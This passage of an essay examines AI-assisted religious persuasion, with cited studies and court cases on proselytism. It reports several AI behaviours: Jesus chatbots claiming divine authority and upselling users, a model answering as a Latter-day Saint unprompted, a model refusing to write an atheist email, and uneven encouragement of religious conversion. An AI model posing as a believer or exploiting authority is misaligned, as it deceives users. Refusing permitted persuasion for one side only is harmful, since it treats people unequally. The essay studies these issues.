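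But skill can also make a bad reason look good, so a weaker form of the objection still holds. The recipient needs a realistic way to find the argument's flaws. The best reply is that he can consult an AI himself, as some believers already do. Tawheed Khan, a hospital administrator in Leeds, says in Hyphen's *AI has ‘revolutionised’ Islamic learning. Is it coming for scholars next?* (2025) that he would usually ask ChatGPT so as not to "pester a shaikh or an imam". Nica, an Anglican, uses it almost daily to study scripture even though her pastor wants her to stop, according to an AFP story in Dawn. The brother could paste in his sister's letter and get a list of objections within seconds. If he is a barrister and she hates writing, her use of AI may only bring her closer to his level.

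This reply works much better for a letter than for the chatbot in the fourth request. The brother can set a letter aside for a week, but the stranger is in a live conversation and gets another long message as soon as he responds. He also believes he is talking with a person, so he may not realize that he needs a machine's help to keep up.

The second AI may not be a fair judge, either. Khan's ChatGPT has learned that he is a Hanafi Sunni and can fit its answers to that. That helps when he wants to know how to pray, but if he asked whether a Christian friend's letter made a good point, he might get a Hanafi's objections instead. The brother would do better to ask what is right and wrong in his sister's letter than to ask for help answering her.

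If both siblings leave the arguing to AI, neither may end up thinking much about God. Peter Hershock, a practising Buddhist who works on AI at the East-West Center in Honolulu, says in The Star's *From 'BuddhaBot' to US$1.99 chats with AI Jesus* (2026) that the perfection of effort is crucial to Buddhist spirituality, and that an AI offering to remove some of the effort is dangerous. Rabbi Gilah Langner told AFP that Jewish law has many interpretations and that Jews need other Jews. Mill, too, wanted people to hear objections from someone who believed them. The brother can get objections from an AI, but he would learn something different from a friend who had left the same church and could tell him why.

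### Testimony with no life behind it

The argument from sincerity is narrower than the others, and i​t is also the strongest:

1. A testimony has force because the speaker lived through what it describes.
2. An AI has not stopped drinking, buried a child or felt that God answered a prayer.
3. So an AI that tells such a story as its own deceives anyone who is moved by it.

Gretchen Huizinga's article on evangelism, which the Lausanne Movement published in October 2025, relies on something like the first two premises. She writes that evangelism involves testimony of "lived experience" with Jesus, and that machines can simulate life but never replicate it. She also values physical presence because it shows that someone "cared enough to show up in person". She accepts AI as an aid to human evangelists but not as a replacement. It could translate scripture, for example, or take over office work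 so that evangelists have more time for people. Chase Cappo, the guest on the Lausanne Movement podcast *Can Artificial Intelligence Lead Someone to Jesus?*, is more hopeful. He presents AI trained on biblical truth as a "redemptive alternative" to secular AI.

Christians have an old reply to the demand for sincerity. In his letter to the Philippians, Paul says that some people preach Christ out of envy and rivalry, and he rejoices that they preach him at all. Augustine later argued against the Donatists, a strict North African church, that a baptism is valid even if the man who performs it is a sinner. By the same reasoning, perhaps a machine's lack of a life of its own doesn't spoil the message it delivers.

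That is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI should never speak about religion. An argument from the order of the universe, or from the suffering of children, is as strong from an AI as from a philosopher, because the reader can assess it without knowing who wrote it. But Paul's rivals weren't inventing a past for themselves. "I drank for twenty years until I prayed" is evidence only if it happened to someone, so the reply doesn't answer the narrow argument.

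Drafting help passes this test when the person who signs the letter lived through what it describes and means what it says. The brother will assume the letter is his sister's, and he is right if the memories are hers and she has read every line. She doesn't need to say that an AI helped, just as she wouldn't need to mention a friend who fixed her grammar.

He might still be wrong about how much effort the letter took. People often value a letter partly for that effort, and he may picture her struggling over it for an evening when it took her two minutes. That seems a small deception in most families, but it becomes a serious one if he asks whether she wrote it herself and she lies.

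### Posing as a believer

The group in the fourth request wants its chatbot to pass as a human believer. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, rejects this in general terms. According to *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*, a report on the US Catholic bishops' site, the note holds that "misrepresenting AI as a person should always be avoided" and that doing so for fraudulent purposes is a grave ethical violation.

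The group might answer that its stories are true because it collected them from members, and that the chatbot only passes them on. In that case the chatbot can write, "A member called Daniel told us how he stopped drinking," without pretending to be Daniel. The pretense adds only the stranger's false belief that Daniel is writing to them and cares whether they reply.

A chatbot can have a religious title without posing as a human. In 2024 the Zen priest Jundo Cohen ordained Emi Jido, an AI that its makers describe as a nonhuman Buddhist priest. Cohen says it is not meant to replace human interactions, and the company has held back its release partly over ethical questions. Buddhists can disagree about whether a machine can be a priest, but anyone given that description would know that Emi Jido isn't human.

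### Speaking as Jesus or a guru

Other chatbots speak as Jesus. *A Bunch of Incredibly Sleazy AI Apps Are Claiming to Be Jesus* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that the South African philosopher Anné Verhoef questioned five of them, all run by for-profit companies, and found that four claimed to be him. "I am the son of God," one said, "and the one who died for the sins of humanity." When Verhoef asked whether there is a hell, three said yes and two avoided a direct answer.

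Few users can really think they are talking to Jesus. *Artificial intelligence Jesus chatbots’ challenge for theology*, Verhoef's own account of the study, quotes the website of one of the five chatbots, which introduces it as "an AI version of Jesus Christ". The makers could compare the chatbot to an actor in a passion play, whom nobody in the audience mistakes for Jesus.

Comparing the chatbot to an actor playing Jesus works until a user asks for advice. The actor has a script that the audience can compare with the Gospels, and he doesn't tell an audience member whether to leave her husband. The chatbot does answer such questions, and it attaches Jesus's authority to whatever the model produces. It may also use that authority to sell things. Graham Martin, an atheist podcaster, told the Associated Press that the AI Jesus in the app Text With Jesus encouraged him to upgrade to the premium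 version. Catloaf Software's *Text With Jesus* page also offers voicemails from biblical figures "in their own voice and tone", although nobody knows what Jesus sounded like. The app's creator says that most users embrace it despite complaints of blasphemy, according to FOX 29's *'Text With Jesus' AI chatbot app grows rapidly despite blasphemy criticism*, but popularity isn't evidence that the complaints are wrong.

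An AI can quote Jesus, explain what Christians think he would say, or play him in a story. It should not claim his authority in order to urge a real person to convert.

Sikh authorities object to such imitations even when nobody is deceived. In 2003 the Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee, the elected body that manages Sikh shrines in Punjab, passed a resolution against actors playing the gurus, and in 2019 a sub-committee extended it to animation. In May 2025 the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee withdrew an AI-animated video about Guru Gobind Singh after Sikh organisations protested. In ThePrint's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee takes down video after backlash over AI depiction*, Dharam Singh, who wrote an encyclopedia of Sikhism, says the main reason for the ban on actors is that someone who plays the Guru cannot be like him and will go on to play other roles. An AI model can switch from playing the Guru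 to playing someone else within a minute.

That December, five senior clergy meeting at the Akal Takht, the highest Sikh seat of temporal authority, banned AI and animated portrayals of the gurus, their families and Sikh martyrs (Babushahi, *No AI films on Sikh Gurus, no beach or palace Anand Karaj*, 2025). One critic agreed with the order but complained that the SGPC itself was still showing villagers an animated film about Guru Gobind Singh's sons (Sikh Siyasat News, *Akal Takht Directive Prohibiting Films on Sikh Guru’s and Sikh Shaheed’s*).

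The order is aimed at films, but a chatbot that answered as Guru Nanak would invite the same objection. An AI company with users of every religion doesn't have to enforce Sikh law on all of them. Its AI can still warn someone who wants an animated guru for outreach to Sikhs that many Sikhs would find it deeply offensive. If a missionary wants a video in which Guru Nanak tells Sikhs to accept Jesus, the AI should refuse, because the video would invent statements by a revered teacher to convert his own followers. It should also refuse to make a video in which Jesus tells churchgoers that there is no God.

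### What a label can repair

Cameron Pak, a Christian software engineer, has drawn up criteria for Christian apps. An app must clearly identify itself as AI and must not fabricate scripture. Both requirements are needed because identifying an app as AI solves some problems but not others, such as invented verses.

| Problem | Does the label repair it? |
|---|---|
| The stranger thinks a human believer is writing | Yes, if he sees it before he starts confiding |
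| He doesn't know that the group wants to convert him | No, the group has to tell him that as well |
| The chatbot invents a verse of scripture | No, somebody has to check the verse |
| The chatbot speaks with the authority of Jesus | Only in part |
| He grows attached to the chatbot | Probably not |
| A hundred other groups also write to him | No |

Invented scripture is a practical problem for Sikhs in particular. A member of the SGPC's expert panel on AI writes in The Tribune that chatbots with Sikh branding produce fabricated verses "though with usual disclaimers". In November 2026 the head of the Akal Takht was still calling such verses a serious challenge, according to the Punjabi-language news site Jagbani. Someone who already knows the scripture may spot a false verse, but a possible convert usually can't, even after reading a warning that AI can make mistakes. A chatbot for seekers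 should therefore copy verses from a checked text and give the reference.

Users' attachment to an AI is harder to deal with. Chris Breed, who runs the company behind an AI Jesus that charges by the minute, says of its users, "They're your friend. You've made an attachment," though they know they are paying for software. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) recounts the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who knew even better that he was dealing with software. In 2022 he claimed that the LaMDA model he was testing, which he had been teaching to meditate, was conscious. If an engineer can come to feel that way about a program he is testing, a lonely man may become attached to a chatbot that asks about his day before turning to religion.

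Another of Pak's rules is that "AI cannot pray for you, because the AI is not alive". A chatbot can show a visitor the words of a prayer, as a prayer book does, but it shouldn't tell him that it has prayed for him.

Suppose the group in the fourth request agrees to all this. Its chatbot will introduce itself as an AI that wants to convert people, and it will quote only real verses and real members. The group still wants it to write to thousands of strangers. That would still bother people, and no member would have read the messages. An AI could instead help the group write an advertisement that invites curious people to start a conversation, so that the number of conversations depends on how many people want one. The chatbot's replies should be short enough to think about. A member should read a sample of the conversations, with the visitors' knowledge, and take over when someone talks about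 stopping their medicine or giving away money. A visitor who is moved by Daniel's story should also be able to ask to meet him.

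## Whether AI treats joining and leaving a faith alike

An AI could follow all these rules when it helps a church and still be unfair if it refused the same help to an atheist group. One way to test for unfairness is to swap the religions in a request, so that a Hindu drawn to Catholicism becomes a Catholic drawn to Hinduism. Another is to swap joining for leaving, so that a man who wants help bringing a friend into Islam instead wants help persuading him to leave it.

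An AI passes this test whether it urges caution on everyone or encourages everyone, so passing doesn't show that its policy is good. Failing doesn't prove bias either, because two religions may differ in a way that matters to the person asking. But anyone who defends an uneven answer should be able to say what that difference is.

### Questioning people out of a faith

Missionaries have written codes of conduct for themselves, and it is fair to ask whether people who try to deconvert others meet the same standards. The philosopher Peter Boghossian introduced one well-documented deconversion method, Street Epistemology, in *A Manual for Creating Atheists*, where he compared faith to a "virus of the mind". The Street Epistemology Facebook group's *The Complete Street Epistemology Guide* (2018) drops that comparison and also applies the method to other beliefs, such as alternative medicine and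 conspiracy theories, but says religion is still the most common topic.

*Street Epistemology* (Hitchens, 2022) lists the usual steps. The questioner builds rapport and gets the other person's informed consent, then establishes exactly what she believes, how confident she is and what her main reasons are. He checks whether each reason really matters to her before they examine how reliable it is. Suppose a Christian says that faith makes her sure Jesus is real. The guide's "outsider test" is to ask whether a Hindu has faith that Vishnu is real. She will usually agree, and the questioner then asks how faith can show which of them is right. He hopes this question will bother her for the rest of the day, but he doesn't argue that Christianity is false.

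Much of the guide's advice would satisfy a strict missionary code. It tells questioners to ask strangers for a few minutes, set a timer, and wish a nice day to anyone who declines. It also says they should never use the method where it would put someone in danger. The guide invites believers to try the same questions on atheists, which meets Thiessen's criterion of granting others the same right.

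The guide does worse on openness. It advises a questioner who is asked what he believes to offer to discuss it after the interview. If the other person seems prejudiced against atheists, it advises him to say he thinks gods are unlikely, without using the word "atheist". It also advises him not to use the locally dominant religion as his comparison, since people may assume he wants to convert them to it. The guide says changing beliefs isn't the express goal, yet it tells him to pick a belief he finds implausible, measure confidence before and after, and "sow seeds of doubt".

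Most people would say that a missionary was hiding his purpose if he stopped students to ask how they find meaning in life, avoided the word "Christian" and put off questions about his church. The atheist is doing much the same. More recent advice on the website Street Epistemology (2026) is better, because it tells questioners to be truthful about their intentions and to ask themselves whether they would be comfortable having the method used on them. A questioner who followed this advice could begin, "I'm an atheist, and I'd like to ask how you came to believe in God."

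The Stream, a Christian publication, calls the method "manipulative as can be", because it leads believers to where they can't state a reason and leaves them to doubt that there is one. That seems too harsh if the questioner has been open about what he is doing. Someone who can't answer a question may discover a real gap in her reasons, and she is free to look for a better answer afterward.

*Against Street Epistemology*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, makes a stronger objection. It argues that the method isn't neutral, because it assumes that people are justified in a belief only if they can explain and defend how they reached it. Much knowledge is more like a skill. A novice weightlifter can't say why he leaned forward in a squat, though an experienced one would see the reason. Similarly, a woman who can't defend her faith in a five-minute conversation on the pavement may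 only be bad at defending her beliefs. A practitioner who hosts a Russian group replied that the purpose isn't to find flaws, and that the other person may have the better reasons. An AI that suggests such questions should add that failing to answer one doesn't show that a belief is false.

The guide also discourages questioners from presenting evidence, on the theory that people respond by holding their beliefs more firmly. The experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest otherwise, at least for conspiracy theories, where evidence accounted for most of the change in belief.

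### Twenty models, fourteen religions

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, May 2026) reported a large swap test of AI advice. The researchers chose 14 religions and worldviews, including atheism and agnosticism, and paired each with every other in both directions, giving 182 ordered pairs. For each pair, an imaginary user told the AI that he had belonged to the first religion all his life and felt drawn toward the second. He ended with "Tell me your thoughts about this." Twenty models each answered all 182 prompts, giving 3,640 responses.

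Another model, GPT 5.4, then scored each response from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement). To check its scores, six people rated 28 of the responses, four from each point on the scale. GPT 5.4 came within one point of the human consensus 88% of the time. This agreement is reassuring, but the sample was small, and the raters knew the research was about bias.

Two formulas summarize how a model behaves. For a religion *r*, *J* is the average score when the user wants to join it, and *L* is the average score when he wants to leave it. *R* is the number of religions, and 8 is twice the midpoint of the scale:

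Supportiveness = (1/*R*) × Σ (*J* + *L* − 8)

Asymmetry = (1/*R*) × Σ |*J* − *L*|

Supportiveness shows whether a model tends to encourage changes of religion in general. Asymmetry shows how differently it treats joining and leaving the same religion. Here is what one religion would contribute to each sum:

| Joining | Leaving | Supportiveness | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 + 3 − 8 = 0 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
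| 6 | 6 | 6 + 6 − 8 = 4 | 6 − 6 = 0 |

The model in the first row looks neutral about change overall, but it nudges people toward this religion. The model in the second row strongly encourages every change and treats joining and leaving alike.

Every move into one religion is a move out of another, so the 14 differences between joining and leaving must add up to zero. A model that disfavours one religion will therefore seem to favour others. Suppose a model gives a neutral 4 to every move except those involving Jehovah's Witnesses, with 1 for anyone who wants to join them and 7 for anyone who wants to leave. Each of the other 13 religions then averages about 4.2 for joining and 3.8 for leaving, so the model appears to favour them all slightly, even though it treats them identically. A small apparent preference for one religion may therefore only reflect a bias against another.

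All 20 models treated joining and leaving unevenly to some degree. On average they favoured Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. Catholics and Jehovah's Witnesses were the only groups on which all the models agreed. Every model was more supportive of joining the Catholic Church than of leaving it, and the reverse was true for the Witnesses. The odds that a model would encourage someone to join were 67% lower for the Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher.

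The models disfavoured atheism and agnosticism more mildly than they did the Jehovah's Witnesses. They generally supported people who wanted to become atheists or agnostics, though they were even more supportive of those who wanted to leave atheism or agnosticism. They usually warned users who were drawn to the Witnesses.

The models also disagree in ways that the averages don't show. Buddhism averages close to even only because some models clearly favoured it and others clearly disfavoured it. The answer a Buddhist gets therefore depends a good deal on which company's product he uses.

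Only Anthropic's Claude models discouraged change overall. Of six models the researchers examined more closely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 differentiated least between religions and xAI's Grok 4.20 the most. Grok warned a Catholic drawn to Buddhism against "spiritual tourism", but told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that the feeling might be "what Christians call grace". DeepSeek v3.1 answered an agnostic drawn to the Latter-day Saints as if it belonged to their church, writing that "we believe in continuing revelation", although nobody had asked it to pose as a believer.

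Most of the unevenness was subtler than this, appearing in a model's tone or the next steps it proposed. Nobody measured whether the unevenness changes what users do. The users were imaginary, and each wrote one message and gave no reason for their interest. The pattern stayed much the same in a small check with other wordings, such as "I have decided" instead of "I am feeling drawn toward".

All but one of the authors work at Brigham Young University (BYU), which belongs to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The other is at the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which helped fund the research. The church has a stake in what AI says to people who are thinking of joining or leaving it, and according to BYU, one of the church's apostles gave the keynote address at the Athens summit where the work was announced. But Israelsen and colleagues published their prompt and many complete responses,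 and their own church is in neither the top three nor the bottom three. They take no position on whether an AI should encourage or challenge conversions. They say only that it should be consistent, and they don't claim that every asymmetry is bias.

### Help for people who want to persuade

The experiment tested only how AI responds to seekers, since the imaginary users wanted advice about their own lives. It can't show whether an AI would write as good a letter for a Sikh as for a Catholic, or help an atheist as readily as either. No published test seems to have compared this across religions, though there is some fragmentary evidence.

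*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) gives one example in which a user asked Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, for a persuasive email encouraging atheism. The model refused on the grounds that it didn't encourage "particular religious or non-religious beliefs". That rule would be even-handed if the model applied it to everyone, but the example doesn't include a matching request for an email encouraging Christianity, so we can't tell whether it did. The model is also long out of date.

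*When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) mentions a 2024 study in which AI models simulated debates between a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Jew. The Christian won disproportionately often in Arabic, English and Russian. This study comes closer to the question because the models had to argue for each religion, but a model could argue well for the Hindu and still declare the Christian the winner.

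In *Divine LLaMAs* (2024), researchers asked Meta's Llama models to answer as followers of various religions. The newer models refused most often when the follower was Jewish (7.7%) or Muslim (7.4%). Caution about offensive stereotypes may explain this. If the same caution carried over to outreach, Muslims would be refused help with writing an invitation to their faith more often than Buddhists.

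A proper test could reuse the 182 pairs. For each pair, a member of the second religion would ask for a letter to a friend in the first. Researchers could compare how often each model refused and how many warnings it added, and members of each religion could judge whether the letter represented their beliefs fairly. Researchers should also request letters with an invented testimony, because an AI that will lie for members of one religion but not another isn't even-handed.

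### Whether leaving religion out is neutral

An AI can also influence people's religion when nobody has mentioned religion. A man who asks how to forgive his brother might hear about therapy and journaling, or about prayer. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on 150 such questions and asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. Axios reports that people expected religion 45% to 59% of the time, depending on the topic, while the models mentioned it in only 5% to 16% of answers. The gap was wide even for grief, where the figures were 59% and 16%.

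The gap between people and models is probably smaller for ordinary questions. Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions, many of them selected because a good answer would likely involve religion, and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people and models. They also told people to imagine a conversation between "two ordinary people", who may expect different things from each other than from a chatbot.

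Some of their examples are weak too. In one, a model answered "How old is the universe?" with 13.8 billion years and didn't mention a creation story. In another, they describe a response as silent on religion, although it suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". Still, a model that often recommends therapists and rarely mentions clergy leaves out people many users would want to talk to.

The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI) produced both this research and the conversion study. Its four universities include Baptist, Latter-day Saint and Catholic institutions (Deseret News, 2026). CEFE-AI (2026) says in its slides that it is "not a proselytizing effort", but its members think that "secularism is not necessarily neutrality", as Wingate and colleagues put it. A columnist in The Blaze (2026) goes further and argues that an AI that leaves faith out teaches people which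 answers belong in serious conversation.

The opposite worry is that an AI that keeps bringing up religion will seem to be proselytizing, for example by offering a psalm to a grieving atheist who asked how to sleep. The AI would also have to decide whose religion to mention, and in the United States it might end up mentioning Christianity to everyone. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't want religion in every answer.

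Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026), in *FaithfulBench*, looked at what happens when the person asking is a believer. They gave five models moral dilemmas from eight traditions, one of them secular, and had two other AI judges (one of them also among the models tested) score the advice. A score of −1 meant that it went against the user's own tradition, and +1 that a wise member of the tradition would endorse it. After each answer, the user pushed back. Here are the average scores after that for Catholics and Sunni Muslims, whose traditions the models served worst:

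| What the model knew | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user's religion | −0.03 |
| One line saying that the user practises it | +0.40 |
| A full guide to advising such a person | +0.71 |

Without the one line, the models tended to treat religious duties as options and guilt as a feeling to relieve. In one case, a new employee had a weekly meeting that clashed with Friday prayers. A model correctly told him that the congregational prayer was an obligation, then called missing it "a strategic choice". Kadous and colleagues describe this approach as a "secular therapeutic default" presented as neutral. A Muslim who took such advice for years might gradually stop practising, even though the advice includes no argument against their faith.

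*FaithfulBench* rewards an AI for keeping believers to their religion, which is a separate problem. In one dilemma, a Catholic has to decide about assisted dying for a father with cancer. GPT-5.6 Terra explained why the Church forbids it and suggested calling a priest. When the user then asked the model to set the faith aside and say what was sensible, it did so, and its score fell from +1 to −1.

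One way to test for equal treatment is to swap the religious and secular sides of a request. If an atheist asked an AI to set her atheism aside and explain what a priest would advise about assisted dying, hardly anyone would want it to refuse. A Catholic should be equally free to ask for a secular view. The AI could give one and add that the Church would still consider assisted dying wrong. If it refused, it would be trying to keep her in her religion, which is no more neutral than trying to get her to leave.

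No answer is neutral about everything, so the best an AI can do is let the user decide. When a man asks how to forgive his brother and doesn't mention religion, the AI can suggest talking to a friend, a counsellor or a member of the clergy if he has one, which assumes nothing about him. It shouldn't guess his religion from his name. If he says he is a Muslim, the AI can draw on what Islam teaches about forgiveness.

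### Which differences are fair

Some uneven treatment reflects real differences between religions. An AI isn't biased against the Druze, for example, if it tells someone he can't become one. But a rule against converts can't explain much of what Israelsen and colleagues found, since none of their 14 groups refuses all converts.

A more plausible reason is that some groups are riskier to join. A *high-control group* closely governs its members' contacts, information and daily life, and makes leaving hard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Jewish user that the Jehovah's Witnesses had the characteristics of one. It said they shun former members, discourage outside research, and had wrongly predicted the end of the world for 1914, 1925 and 1975. It told an agnostic that the group's rule against blood transfusions had led to deaths.

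Someone thinking of joining should know about the shunning and the ban on blood transfusions. Both could affect her whether or not the Witnesses are right about God, and she may not hear about them at the first few meetings. The failed predictions are different because they bear on whether the religion is true. An AI may mention them, but then it should be as willing to raise awkward facts about the claims of other religions. Claude also made a hostile guess about how millions of people would see the Jewish user when it told her that the Witnesses "would view your Jewish background as essentially worthless".

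Calling a religious group "high-control" is a judgment that most current members would reject. Former members' accounts are important evidence about what leaving is like, but people who left unhappily are more likely to give them. An AI can avoid much of the argument over the label by describing what the group does and letting readers decide what to call it.

It can also put the same questions to every group:

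- What would a new member have to give up?
- What happens to people who leave?
- Does the group restrict medical care or contact with outsiders?
- What do both current and former members say about it?

AI will give different answers to different people considering conversion, and that is fair. GPT 5.4 advised a Protestant drawn to Jehovah's Witnesses to read former members' testimonies. It advised another Protestant, who was drawn to Orthodox Christianity, to attend services and talk to a priest. Both suggestions were sensible, but each user would have benefited from both kinds of advice.

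Documented harm should count equally whether a church is large and respected or small and unpopular. If an AI mentions deaths from refused transfusions to a man who wants to become a Jehovah's Witness, it should be ready to mention child abuse by clergy to a father who wants to enrol his son as a Catholic altar server. All 20 models leaned toward the Catholic Church, and nothing in the study shows that they did so because the Church has done less harm.

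The risks of a high-control group also don't justify everything the models did. Shunning is a reason to be careful about joining the Witnesses, but it is more immediate for a member who wants to leave, because his parents may stop speaking to him next week. An AI should therefore urge caution in both cases. If it warns the newcomer at length but congratulates the leaver, it is using shunning only as an argument against the group. The leaver needs to hear what he might lose, and he may want help finding a place to live or other former members to talk to before he tells anyone.

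### The husband and the seeker

An AI that helps the husband in the second request argue against his wife's faith should also help a believing husband make an equally good case to his atheist wife. It would fail if it gave the believer a warm letter about hope but lectured the atheist husband on respecting his wife's beliefs.

In both cases the AI can ask the husband what his wife has said about her reasons, and offer two or three honest arguments and the best replies to them. It should tell both men to be open about what they are doing. If either man wants a list of innocent-sounding questions to slip into conversation over several weeks, the AI should decline. He could instead say, "I'd like to understand how you know that, and I'll admit I'm hoping to change your mind."

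The devout wife may have more to lose than the atheist one. She might lose her friends and, in some communities, her safety, so the AI has good reason to raise these risks with her husband. This is because of her situation, not the direction of the change, so if the atheist wife had a strictly secular family that would cut her off for converting, the AI should raise that with the believing husband too.

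The seeker in the fifth request wants the strongest case for Islam, for herself. Because she asked for one side, the AI can give it without putting an objection after every paragraph. It should do the same if she asks for the strongest case for Christianity or atheism, or if she is a Muslim who wants the strongest case for leaving Islam. The AI can add a short note that there are serious replies and that it can set them out too, as long as it does so in every version.

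She can run a rough version of the test herself by asking for the case for another religion in a new conversation and comparing the two. One pair of answers won't prove much, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. But if one case sounds like a believer wrote it and the other reads like an encyclopedia entry, she should ask for the weaker one again.

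## What law says about religious persuasion

A person who reads a case for Islam and becomes a Muslim is exercising a right that governments may never limit. A husband also has a right to argue with his wife about her faith, but governments may restrict that right in some circumstances.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes the freedom to change one's religion. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most countries, instead uses the wording freedom "to have or to adopt" a religion or belief, and forbids coercion that would impair that freedom. Heiner Bielefeldt, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, explains in *Elimination of all forms of religious intolerance* (2012) that both wordings protect people who leave a religion, including those who become atheists.

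Bielefeldt treats the right to change one's own religion and the right not to be forced to convert as absolute. The right to try to convert others covers only persuasion without coercion, and a government may limit it. Any limit must have a basis in law, serve a recognised aim such as public safety or other people's rights, and be narrow, proportionate and non-discriminatory. The government bears the burden of showing that the limit is necessary. For children, Bielefeldt prefers judging maturity case by case to setting a fixed age.

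He bases the right to persuade partly on freedom of expression, which the treaty protects in any medium. So a law against using AI to write religious messages would presumably have to meet much the same conditions as a law against printing them.

These rights bind governments, not AI companies, so an AI that declines to write the volunteer's campaign for the widow doesn't violate his rights. Bielefeldt makes a similar distinction about missionaries' own codes of conduct, which he values but says governments must not enforce.

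### A doorstep conversation in Crete

The leading case on when a government may punish religious persuasion is the European Court of Human Rights' *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993). Minos Kokkinakis had become a Jehovah's Witness in 1936, and Greek police had arrested him more than sixty times for proselytism. In March 1986 he and his wife called on Georgia Kyriakaki in Sitia, told her they brought good news, and read to her from scripture. Her husband, the cantor at a local Orthodox church, called the police, who arrived after the couple had been there ten or fifteen minutes.

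A law from Greece's dictatorship of the 1930s made proselytism a crime. It covered any attempt to undermine someone's religious beliefs by offering benefits, by fraud, or by taking advantage of "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". The first court sentenced Kokkinakis and his wife to four months in prison for trying to convert Mrs Kyriakaki. An appeal court acquitted his wife and reduced his sentence to three months, which he could convert into a fine. The appeal court found that he had analysed scripture so skilfully that Mrs Kyriakaki, who lacked "adequate grounding in doctrine", could not challenge him. She testified that the conversation had not influenced her beliefs.

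The European judges found that the conviction interfered with Kokkinakis's freedom to manifest his religion, that published Greek rulings had made the law clear enough for him to know the risk, and that the conviction served the legitimate aim of protecting other people's rights. The remaining question was whether convicting him was necessary in a democratic society.

The judges distinguished bearing Christian witness from "improper proselytism", drawing on a 1956 World Council of Churches report. Improper proselytism could mean offering material or social advantages to gain members, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, or even using violence or brainwashing. Greece was allowed to punish such conduct, but its courts had repeated the words of the statute without showing what Kokkinakis had done wrong. The judges ruled by six votes to three that Greece had violated his freedom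 of religion.

The court also said that it did not have to define improper proselytism, and two of the judges who voted for Kokkinakis thought this left governments too much room. Judge Pettiti wrote that the Greek law could be used to punish the slightest attempt to convince someone, and that ordinary laws could deal with real abuses. Judge Martens argued that a state has to be neutral between religions, so it has no standard for judging which approaches are improper. He also doubted stories of brainwashing, citing a study for the Dutch parliament that had found no evidence of it in the Netherlands.

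Martens is right about vague terms, but some of the examples are clear. A court can establish that a missionary offered someone a scholarship, or lied about who he was, without deciding whether his religion is true. It would find it much harder to say when an argument exploits someone's inexperience. Under the Greek appeal court's reasoning, a great many people who used AI to argue about religion would be guilty, because the AI would argue more skilfully than most recipients.

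The dissenting judges had a better point about openness. Mrs Kyriakaki said she would not have let the couple in if they had told her they were Jehovah's Witnesses, and Judges Foighel and Loizou thought that teaching a religion means not using false pretexts. Martens replied that there was at worst "a trivial lie". Prison seems out of proportion to a lie like that, but the group in the fourth request wants to tell a bigger one to thousands of people.

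### Officers, airmen and a woman in distress

Three Pentecostal officers in the Greek air force tried to convert lower-ranking airmen and some civilians. One airman said one officer had raised religion with him about thirty times and another about fifty. They were always polite, but the discussions bothered him. A second airman said he felt obliged to take part because the officers outranked him.

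In *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights accepted air force officers' convictions for trying to convert airmen under their command. It reasoned that a civilian can walk away from an unwelcome conversation, but a subordinate may find it hard to rebuff a superior, who may not realise he is applying pressure. The court also considered that the penalties would take effect only if the officers reoffended within three years.

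The third airman's case is more doubtful. He testified that he had started the conversations himself and that nobody had pressed him to join, but his father said the opposite. The Greek appeal court found that the officers had exploited their rank, and the European judges deferred to it by seven votes to two.

The judges sided with the officers on their attempts to convert civilians. One civilian, Anastassia Zounara, sought the officers out because her husband had joined the Pentecostal Church, their marriage was breaking down, and she wanted to understand him. By her account, they told her that she and her children were possessed by the devil. She developed psychological problems and eventually cut all ties with the officers. The judges found no improper pressure and pointed out that she had been able to leave. That is a weak reason, because people can also leave someone who has put improper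 pressure on them.

Still, the ruling means distress alone doesn't make it a crime to preach to an adult, so the volunteer's three messages to the widow would probably be legal. An AI can decline to write two of them anyway, because refusing to draft a message needs much less justification than punishing the person who sends it.

The part about rank is also useful outside the armed forces. If a manager asks an AI to write weekly invitations to his church for the six people he supervises, the AI should tell him that they may not feel free to refuse. It could suggest posting a single notice on the staff board instead, so that nobody has to answer him.

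### The American approach

American law restricts preachers less. In Cantwell v. Connecticut (1940), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Jehovah's Witness who had stopped two Catholics in the street and, with their permission, played them a record attacking their church. Three years later, in Martin v. Struthers, it struck down a city's ban on ringing doorbells to hand out leaflets. The Court reasoned that householders could decide whether to receive visitors and could put up a sign to keep them away. In 2002 it also rejected an Ohio village's rule requiring a permit to promote a cause door to door.

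This approach lets the recipient decide, which works well if refusing is easy. A household can refuse missionaries with a sign on the gate, but the sign doesn't block a chatbot's messages to a phone.

American courts also avoid judging doctrine. In United States v. Ballard (1944), prosecutors had charged leaders of the "I AM" movement with fraud, partly for claiming that they could heal the sick. The Supreme Court held that a jury could not decide whether their religious claims were true. The jury could still consider whether the leaders honestly believed them. A chatbot has no honest beliefs, so a court would have to ask what the people running it believed.

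### Conversion laws in India and Nepal

India's constitution protects a right to "propagate" religion. In Rev. Stanislaus v. State of Madhya Pradesh (1977), India's Supreme Court held that this means spreading a religion by explaining its tenets, but gives no right to convert another person. The judges reasoned that deliberately converting someone would interfere with that person's freedom of conscience. This reasoning is hard to accept, because someone who hears an argument and changes his mind has used his freedom of conscience. In Kokkinakis, the European Court of Human Rights said that without a right to try to convince others, the freedom to change religion could have no practical effect.

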